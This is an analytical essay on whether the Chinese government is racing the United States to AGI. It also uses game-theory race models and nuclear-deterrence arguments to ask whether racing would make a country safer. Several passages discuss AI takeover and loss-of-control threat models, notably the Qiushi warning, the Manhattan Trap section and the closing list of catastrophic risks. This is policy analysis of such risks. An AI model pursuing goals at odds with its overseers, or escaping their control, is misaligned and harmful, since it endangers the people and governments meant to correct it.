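The Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI, but the public evidence does not show that it is racing to build AGI before the United States. Its goals are easy to confuse with those of several of China's best AI companies, which are trying to build AGI and have talked about it more openly since 2025.

A state is racing, in the sense that matters here, if it puts AGI ahead of its other aims for AI and tries to get there before a rival. Such a policy would leave traces:

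| Sign | A race to AGI | A broad push for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declared goals | Leaders name AGI, a date and a rival | Leaders promise AI in factories, hospitals and offices |
| State money | Large sums go to a few AGI projects | Loans and grants go to many industries |
| Central direction | The state merges laboratories or tells them what to build | Companies choose their own projects within state rules |
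| Computing power | The state gathers scarce chips in a few huge clusters | Many owners keep chips at many sites |
| Secrecy | Leading researchers stop publishing | Companies publish methods and release weights |

### Official goals

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its priorities then were uses such as face recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation. *An anon asks the question*, an April 2025 ChinaTalk article, presents a debate about what followed. One side is a Believer, who thinks China is racing to build AGI, and the other is a Skeptic. The Believer points to spring 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for developing what is often translated as AGI. The Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, as Luong noted in her paper for the congressional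 commission. A couple of months later, a commentary in the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, said that the phrase covered systems able to do several kinds of task, and that these were still in their "early stages".

China's main AI policy today is the AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread the use of AI across the economy. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a cautious phrase that doesn't commit the government to a particular approach. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

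The absence of the term "AGI" proves little, because America's AI Action Plan and the order creating the Genesis Mission do not mention it either. China's official documents come slightly closer than America's to adopting AGI as a goal.

Chinese officials and state researchers use the language of rivalry. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". In May 2026 Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state research institute, wrote in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, that Xi had stressed that faster AI development was "a strategic question" for China. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the same journal, placed China in the "first tier" of AI and at "a critical window". But these statements are about AI as a whole, and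 could equally describe a race to automate factories or a race to AGI.

AI has also risen on the leadership's list of priorities. ChinaTalk's 2025 debate concluded that AI was one important technology among many. By September 2026, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considered it "far and away the technology they care the most about". Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans, unlike China's leaders, read every advance as a sign of whether AGI is close. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise found officials focused on widespread use of AI that they could monitor and steer.

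The party's clearest public statement about superintelligence was a warning published in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. It described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). Sheehan considered this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that people who do not believe in very powerful AI have no reason to fear it, so the warning suggests that some in the party now take the idea seriously. It also gives them a reason not to hurry, although *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down.

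### Proposals for shared rules

China has repeatedly proposed international rules for AI, though a state that expected to win everything by building AGI first would have little reason to want international limits. It released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 (Di, *China's AI Strategy*). In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to start government talks on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (CISS, Tsinghua University, 2026). After the two met again in November, Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails", but the short Chinese record of the meeting gives few details.

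Safety is also part of the domestic debate in China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers. The state newspaper China Daily ran an interview, headlined "Better slow than sorry", in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first (*Superintelligence development*, 2026).

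None of this required China to give up much, because the country that is behind usually gains most from limits on the leader. In June 1946, for example, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons while its own scientists were working on a bomb. China's regulation of its own companies is better evidence, because it does require a sacrifice. Baidu, the search company, demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for permission to offer it to the public. But a licensing rule like this delays a product's release without stopping the company from training its next model.

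### Companies that want AGI

The strongest evidence that China is racing to build AGI comes from its companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". In early 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described AGI as his company's ultimate goal, and by September he was presenting it as a step towards superintelligence. In October NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed.

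Such talk became more common in 2026. In January, Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). A leaked transcript of a May investor meeting showed that Liang was still committed to AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which would be a step towards AI that improves itself.

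Thompson writes that experts who were once certain China was not pursuing AGI are now less sure. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, whom Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier. He says these companies see themselves as fast followers that let American laboratories solve the hard problems of alignment and security, then build on the results.

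Chinese researchers define AGI in different ways. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks it must be able to act in the physical world. So does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly through robots and feedback from their surroundings. If they are right, there may be no sudden intelligence explosion, and a lead of a few months would matter little.

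Not every Chinese company shares the ambition to build AGI. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, has said that the most powerful AI is still far from AGI. A founder's goal of building AGI also doesn't mean there is a national programme to build it. OpenAI was pursuing AGI for years before the US government showed much interest.

### *The Most Dangerous Fiction*

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, disputes the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and means to turn it into lasting dominance. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). His separate article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that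 American companies are the ones racing to AGI.

The claim that China is racing to build AGI came before much of the evidence. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that Altman's warning was a sales pitch. Jacob Helberg said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, also without published evidence.

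Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding is mainly about who promotes the claim that China is racing, and people with a financial interest in a claim can still be right. His argument also needs evidence about what China is doing, and two of the sources that support it are not independent of him. One of his co-authors wrote the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work for their judgement that China does not yet seem bent on racing. ChinaTalk looked directly at Chinese policy and spending and also found that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. But it reached that verdict in early 2025, before much of the companies' recent talk about self-improving AI.

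### Money and central direction

The largest sum in ChinaTalk's debate is the 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years that the Bank of China promised in January 2025. That comes to about $28 billion a year, less than 4% of the $765 billion in AI capital spending that Goldman Sachs models for 2026. The money includes loans and insurance as well as investment, and it is meant for fields including chips, robots, new materials and biological manufacturing. State banks also tend to avoid research as risky as AGI.

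Programmes closer to AGI have been small. An earlier AI "megaproject" divided about $300 million among dozens of research projects, much as the American Genesis Mission has done with a similar sum. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, grouping it with humanoid robots and the Metaverse. The projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters about a hundred times that size. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced their own AGI programmes, but these emphasise uses such as health care and city services.

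China has run a crash programme before. Its "two bombs, one satellite" effort produced nuclear weapons, missiles and the country's first satellite under close state direction. ChinaTalk found that Xi Jinping had praised this kind of mobilisation in general terms without applying it to AGI. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, but hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD got the most prestigious seats at Xi's meeting. In 2026 Transformer still found no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI by training ever larger models would probably require.

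### Computing power

Analysts estimated that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024. In theory that was enough for several clusters of 100,000, but the chips were scattered among smaller data centres, many of which were underused. ChinaTalk's Believer blames American export controls for the lack of large clusters, while the Skeptic argues that investors would have pooled the chips if they had expected AGI soon. The Skeptic has a point, because a country that was short of chips and in a hurry would have more reason to pool them.

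The gap was still wide in late 2026. On 6 November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same amount of electricity. Epoch AI compared only two sites, but the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also sees China as behind nationally. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), he said that China is second and "trailing substantially".

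China could still want to build AGI first even though it is behind. In August 1945 the Soviet Union was years behind the United States in nuclear weapons, and Stalin responded by speeding up his programme. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power, because they have fewer chips and less money. These shortages may partly explain China's interest in practical uses, which could change if Huawei learns to make better chips in larger numbers.

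The gap between China and the United States is smaller in AI models than in data centres. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the analyst Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that the model had shattered the impression that American companies were pulling away. His colleague Jordan Schneider still placed it behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

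### Distillation

One disputed explanation for the smaller gap between models is distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the research behind them. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

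Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. AI companies often distil models, and the practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

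If the accusation is true, it shows that the companies are determined to catch up. It is weaker evidence that they are trying to build AGI, because a company that only wanted to sell a good, cheap chatbot would have the same reason to copy the best one. Distillation also suits Chorzempa's fast followers better than a country trying to finish first, since it requires a stronger model that someone else has already built.

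### Why sell H200 chips to a rival?

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation and was still very useful for training and running large models. Rendall and colleagues take the decision as a sign that Washington has not been racing consistently either. Computing power is America's main advantage, so a government that thought survival depended on reaching AGI first would have a strong reason to keep such chips from its rival.

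American chip sales to China make more sense if the aim is market share. David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. On this view, a country wins if most of the world uses its technology, so selling chips to a rival can help. But if AGI is close and would give its first owner a decisive lead, the revenue does little to make up for helping China build it.

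China's response also fits poorly with a sprint. In July 2026, Schneider described Beijing as unenthusiastic about American chips even when it could get them, and willing to make companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance wait for Chinese ones. A government that expected the race to end within two or three years would probably buy every H200 it could. One that expected competition to last for decades might accept a slower start to build its own chip supply, although fear of depending on a rival could lead to the same choice.

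### Secrecy and what outsiders cannot see

Chinese companies publish far more than Manhattan Project scientists could. DeepSeek and Moonshot release the weights of leading models, and Xi praised openness in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. There are some signs of caution. For example, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, though this is a sensible precaution for any valuable industry.

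An October 2025 document from China's internet regulator hints at AI work that the public cannot see. It forbids officials to put state secrets into AI models that are not cleared to handle them. As Irene Zhang pointed out in ChinaTalk's July discussion, this implies that cleared models exist. They may just be ordinary models running on closed networks, like those the Pentagon uses.

Zhang has also imagined how a more secret programme might begin. In her scenario, a Chinese laboratory develops a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The state then takes the model for its own use, partly nationalises the laboratory and releases only a weaker version to the public. Three of her colleagues gave this a 15% chance. Zakaria objected that officials would first have to recognise how powerful the model was, and that taking it would reverse Xi's message about openness.

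Nobody outside the Chinese government can rule out that China already has a secret AGI programme. A programme on the scale of Colossus 2 would be hard to hide, for the same reasons an American one would be. A few hundred researchers testing new methods on several thousand chips would be much harder to find, and how dangerous they were would depend on whether AGI needs a new idea more than computing power. American intelligence agencies may know more than they have published. The Pentagon's committee on future AI is due to deliver its first findings in January 2027, and these may add to what is publicly known.

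## Would racing to AGI make a country safer?

A country could make itself safer by racing to AGI if it finished first, gained a decisive military advantage, kept control of its AI and avoided a war during the race. These conditions are hard to meet together, because an AI able to defeat any army would give rivals the most reason to fear it and would do the most harm if the country lost control of it. If AGI gave its owner no such advantage, coming second would matter much less, and a race would bring danger for little gain.

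### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out the case for it more carefully than many supporters do. The case rests on four assumptions: (1) AGI is feasible soon; (2) whoever controls it while rivals do not could take control of those rivals, for instance by overwhelming them militarily; (3) a country's security therefore depends on who gets AGI first; and (4) at least one rival is racing or likely to start.

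If all four are true and an authoritarian state wins, it could disarm its rivals, dictate their laws and perhaps stay in power indefinitely, because AI would do the work of soldiers and police who might otherwise refuse orders. Countries that were late to nuclear weapons could still build a deterrent, as the Soviet Union did. Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks the loser of an AI race would get no such chance: "They win and you lose." He also thinks any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce.

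Supporters often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if they both cooperated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with points. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing earns 4 instead of 3 against a rival that holds back, and 2 instead of 0 against a rival that races, so both countries race and get 2 each when they could have had 3.

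Racing may also have benefits besides security. If AI could cure diseases and raise incomes, people would gain from having it sooner. Researchers who work on controlling AI also need powerful models to study, and those models could do some of the research. On this view, slowing down AI would slow down safety research too.

### Kreps's case for speed

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, has a different reason for wanting AGI to come quickly. In an essay in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the wait for AGI is the most dangerous period and that faster progress would shorten it. During the wait, governments do not know how far their rivals have got or how those rivals would react in a crisis. This uncertainty feeds a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety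 make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Her example is the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps also expects AGI to make crises easier to manage. A government could use it to simulate the economic effects of sanctions or estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade. If rivals used similar methods and assumptions in their simulations, they might misread one another less often.

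Kreps's historical example does not fit her argument well, because the arrival of the atomic bomb did not end the uncertainty. All those crises came after it, and the most dangerous, over Cuba, came 13 years after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Kreps thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so speeding it up could save many years of waiting. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another essay in the volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on them. If he is right, speeding up AGI would save little time.

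Kreps assumes that governments can observe one another's progress, for example through published test results and the size of data centres. A secret crash programme would make this harder. Her argument therefore supports a fast and fairly open race, which is very different from a Manhattan Project. She acknowledges that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it.

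### Can a country spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner answered concerns about the dangers of speed by arguing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leading country could give up part of its lead for safety.

A race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016 shows how a larger lead could let a team spend more on safety and still win. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each team's score is its capability minus its spending on safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the leader has a capability of 6 and its rival has 5 and spends nothing on safety, the leader can spend anything less than 1 and still win. A leader with a capability of 8 could spend almost 3.

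A larger lead increases safety in this model, as Aschenbrenner thought. But racing is an unreliable way to get a lead, because the rival may speed up in response. The rival may also steal the leader's work, as Aschenbrenner feared, and copying the finished model's weights could erase the lead overnight. The leader would also have to know how far ahead it was and how long the safety work would take. If it had a 12-month lead but needed 18 months for safety work, it would still have to choose between winning and finishing that work.

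The leader would then have to be willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers alignment but is voluntary. Rendall and colleagues also ask how an American lead would produce the international safety regime that Aschenbrenner wanted. The United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm.

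The behavior of AI companies suggests that developers tend to spend less time on safety when they face competition. Brundage observed in 2025 that leading companies gave outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributed the change partly to better testing methods and partly to competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. A government project with no domestic competitor could avoid some of this pressure, but only if competition with China did not create the same pressure.

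### "The Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main premises of the case for racing but argue that they count against it. The premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence would have to increase military power very suddenly and overcome nuclear deterrence. If the increase were gradual, other states would have time to catch up or interfere.

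These premises imply a risk of war. If China's leaders believed that an American superintelligence would cancel their nuclear deterrent, they would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could escape this danger:

- **China's leaders might not understand what is at stake.** But then they would have no reason to race, and the United States would have no need to race against them.
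- **The United States might hide its project.** This would be very difficult, because superintelligence would probably need enormous data centres, and Soviet spies penetrated even the original Manhattan Project.
- **China might expect to win.** It would then have less reason to attack, but the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Better security does not solve the problem either. China can keep up if it can steal American research, but it has more reason to use force if it cannot.

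If these premises are true, losing control of the AI would also be more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat every army could defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control would be more likely too. To give one state a decisive advantage, an AI would have to surpass all rival AI systems as well as all armies, which probably requires very rapid progress. Methods that controlled last month's model might then fail on this month's, and a government in a race would have less time to find new ones.

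The last danger is to democracy at home. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup easier. The public would also have had little say in a project built quickly and in secret. A race meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end it in the United States, unless the project had safeguards that nobody has yet tested.

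Katzke and Futerman show that the dangers grow with the prize, but they do not estimate how likely the dangers are. Someone who thinks AI will be fairly easy to control can accept much of their reasoning and still want to race. A supporter of racing can also reply that American restraint would not remove these dangers if China built superintelligence anyway.

### The 10% and 20% example

Katzke and Futerman address that reply with an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. If the United States abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one. A Chinese superintelligence would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which the American government considers equally bad. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, and abstaining carries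 a 20% risk. A government that cares only about its own survival would build, even though doing so also risks everyone else's.

Fairly small changes to the example reverse the choice:

| Change | Risk if the US builds | Risk if it abstains | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | Build |
| An agreement cuts the chance that China builds to 5% | 10% | 5% | Abstain |
| Haste raises the risk of losing control to 25% | 25% | 20% | Abstain |
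| Building adds a separate 12% risk of catastrophic war | About 21% | 20% | Abstain |

Katzke and Futerman hope for the first of these changes. The United States can do little about Chinese intentions by building faster, but it might reduce the 20% through an agreement that both sides could verify.

The choice also depends on how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with human extinction. Suppose China would have the same 10% chance of losing control. If the United States abstained, there would be a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. If it built, the chance of extinction would be 10%. Abstaining would be better if dominance were less than about 44% as bad as extinction. Most people would probably consider extinction far worse, but a government might not, because either outcome would end it.

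### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so, and to defect if it expects the other to defect. Cooperating here means not building superintelligence.

In the payoff table in their December 2024 version, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The entry is "2,0" if only the row player cooperates and "0,2" if only the row player defects. By the usual convention, the first number is the row player's payoff, so cooperating earns 10 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. A state would then cooperate whatever its rival did, and there would be no dilemma. If the second number is the row player's payoff, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0, which matches the trust dilemma they describe.

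The table below gives one country's payoffs on that second reading, next to two versions of the prisoner's dilemma:

| Outcome for one country | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | The same game with 12 for racing alone | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
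| Best reply to a rival that holds back | Hold back | Race | Race |
| Best reply to a rival that races | Race | Race | Race |

In the trust dilemma, the right choice depends on how much a country trusts its rival. Let p be the chance that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is worth 10p on average, because a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Cooperating is therefore better when 10p > 1 + p, which means when p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

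This threshold is surprisingly low, as it means a country should hold back even if it thinks its rival is probably cheating. It is low because Katzke and Futerman score holding back alone only one point below racing together, although they also describe being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If a lone cooperator got −100 instead of 0, p would have to exceed about 93%. They could defend the 0 by saying that a race might end in war or extinction, which would leave both countries no better off than the loser. Even so, the claim that imperfect checks would be enough depends heavily on this payoff.

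The payoff for racing alone also matters. If it rises from 2 to 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races.

Racing alone could reasonably be worth either 2 or 12 points to a government. Suppose a clean victory is worth 20 points and a disaster is worth nothing. A government with a 10% chance of winning cleanly would value racing alone at 2, and one with a 60% chance would value it at 12. The disagreement about which game the states are playing is therefore mostly about how likely a lone racer is to avoid war, loss of control and a coup. It is also about what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security above all, but a state that also wanted to dominate others would value victory more.

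### How large must the danger be?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a general condition for when restraint can hold. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff of B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger.

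Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. The two countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is greater, restraint is also stable, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, accelerating gains 0.2 × 80, or 16. Both countries race if the loss from the shared danger is 10, but if it is 20, neither has a reason to break an agreement to hold back.

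But if one country is already accelerating, the danger exists whatever its rival does. In this model, the rival adds no further danger by accelerating too, and it improves its chance of coming first. Racing together is therefore always stable, however large c is. This is why Abraham and colleagues think countries would need ways to verify each other's restraint even after agreeing that a race was too dangerous.

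In these terms, a decisive military advantage makes A − B very large, which favours racing. Katzke and Futerman in effect claim that such an advantage makes c larger still. The RAND researchers don't specify the sizes, and they assume that both governments see the same benefits and dangers. But a government that trusts its own engineers may think c is small while its rival thinks it is large.

They also consider a longer game, in which each round that passes without AGI brings ordinary profits from AI. Suppose accelerating brings a gain of 16 and a loss of 10, so that it is worth 6 more than restraint when AGI arrives, while careful development earns 1 more than accelerating alone in each round without AGI. If both countries must choose a pace and stick to it, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 1 in 7. A belief that AGI is close can therefore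 undermine cooperation, even if nothing else about the technology has changed. It is also far from certain that careful development would be more profitable before AGI arrives.

Recent models of AI companies have similar results. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose capabilities can get ahead of safety research. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. When it is high, both hold back at times to let safety catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative dangers to a model can create conditions for cooperation.

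Restraint may be stable only when the danger is very large. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which two developers are each always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers get 59 points each, but an unsafe developer with a safe rival gets 121.6 if it escapes disaster. Restraint becomes stable, meaning that neither developer gains by abandoning it alone, only when unsafe development has at least a 52% chance of disaster. Above 92%, it is the only stable outcome. These percentages depend on the size of the game's prizes, so they are not forecasts, but the game shows how a large enough prize can make even a 50% risk of disaster seem worth taking.

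*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Each assumes that holding back would only let the other deploy first, with the same danger to both. The danger is then the same whether a player races or holds back, so it doesn't affect the choice. Restraint makes sense only if it lowers the chance that anyone builds the dangerous system. In the RAND model, restraint does lower that chance, as long as the other country also holds back.

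The models also differ on openness, which is central to Kreps's argument. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors find that knowing about each other's capabilities could make a race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut back on safety. Openness may therefore help countries keep an agreement to hold back, but make a race more dangerous if they have no agreement.

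### Would superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

The case for racing and *The Manhattan Trap* share the premise that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed state. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford and another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts this. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion by either. AGI could make a country far richer and its army far stronger without removing a nuclear-armed enemy's ability to destroy its cities.

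To overcome nuclear deterrence, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its enemy's weapons or an almost perfect defence against retaliation. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, without a rehearsal. If such a plan had 1,000 essential steps and each was 99.9% reliable, it would work only about 37% of the time. A more intelligent planner could improve the odds, but it could not be sure of them without a real test.

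The defender has cheap ways to make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys and make some decisions by coin toss, which no AI can predict. If AI made the oceans transparent, the defender could keep missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal. If missile defence became perfect, it could smuggle warheads into the attacker's country instead. Fearon compares this to drug smuggling, which governments have never stopped.

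Fearon suggested that armed forces could protect their nuclear communications by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. The weaknesses that OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models recently found in internet cryptography suggest that encryption alone may be less secure than he expected. But the printed codes would still work, because no amount of computing power can break a message encoded with truly random characters that the sender and receiver keep secret and use only once.

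Fearon is less sure about conventional war. A country whose AI could disable an enemy's communications might win a local conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, before the enemy could adapt. Such a victory would matter a great deal, but it would not let the winner dictate terms to a nuclear power on issues of survival.

Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon partly dismisses superintelligence because nobody can say in advance what it would be able to do. They point out that people once found viruses hard to imagine, yet biological weapons later became a real danger. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis. The objection has some force, since no list of countermeasures can cover methods that nobody has thought of. But the supporters of racing are asking for a costly and dangerous programme, and they have not shown how superintelligence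 would get round known countermeasures.

If Fearon is right, coming second would be far less dangerous than advocates of racing assume. China would also have less reason to attack an American project, although its leaders might do so out of mistaken fear. Fearon worries more that AGI would help terrorists make biological weapons. That danger would threaten both the United States and China, whichever finished first.

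### Inventing AGI and using it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a different reason to doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate. He argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power as they spread through an economy, so the country that uses them most widely gains more than the one that invents them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States rose further, partly because it trained many engineers and used new machine tools across its industries. Such technologies take decades to spread, which gives other countries time to copy them.

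Katzke and Futerman accept much of this argument. Citing an article by Ding and Allan Dafoe, they write that if AI improves gradually, a country need not be at the frontier to stay competitive. They also accept that AGI might give an advantage mainly to countries that spread it through their economies, so they limit their own argument to a superintelligence that arrives suddenly.

Ding's examples are all technologies that people had to learn to use. An AI that could do most cognitive work might help redesign factories and train staff, so it could spread much faster than electricity did. The need for new machines and buildings, and disagreements within organisations about what to change, would still slow its spread. Fearon similarly argues that a brilliant weapon design has no military use until factories have produced the weapon and soldiers have learned to operate it.

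If Ding is right, China's emphasis on using AI in ordinary industries could serve it better than a sprint to AGI. A crash programme in the United States might also take chips, electricity and engineers from the businesses that would turn AI into national strength. But if AI research were automated and progress suddenly sped up, a country that had concentrated on everyday uses could fall far behind.

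### Racing against a country that may not be racing

The case for racing also assumes that a rival is racing or will soon start. The public evidence does not show that the Chinese government is doing so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but that no such certainty exists. A country's behaviour affects what its opponent does. In a trust dilemma, an American Manhattan Project would convince China that holding back was no longer safe. China might then start its own, and Americans could take this as proof that they had been right.

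Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing would increase several dangers: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that together cause a collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. They count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. The arguments for these dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one doesn't rule out the others. Nobody has reliable probabilities for any of them, but if, for illustration, each had a 3% chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

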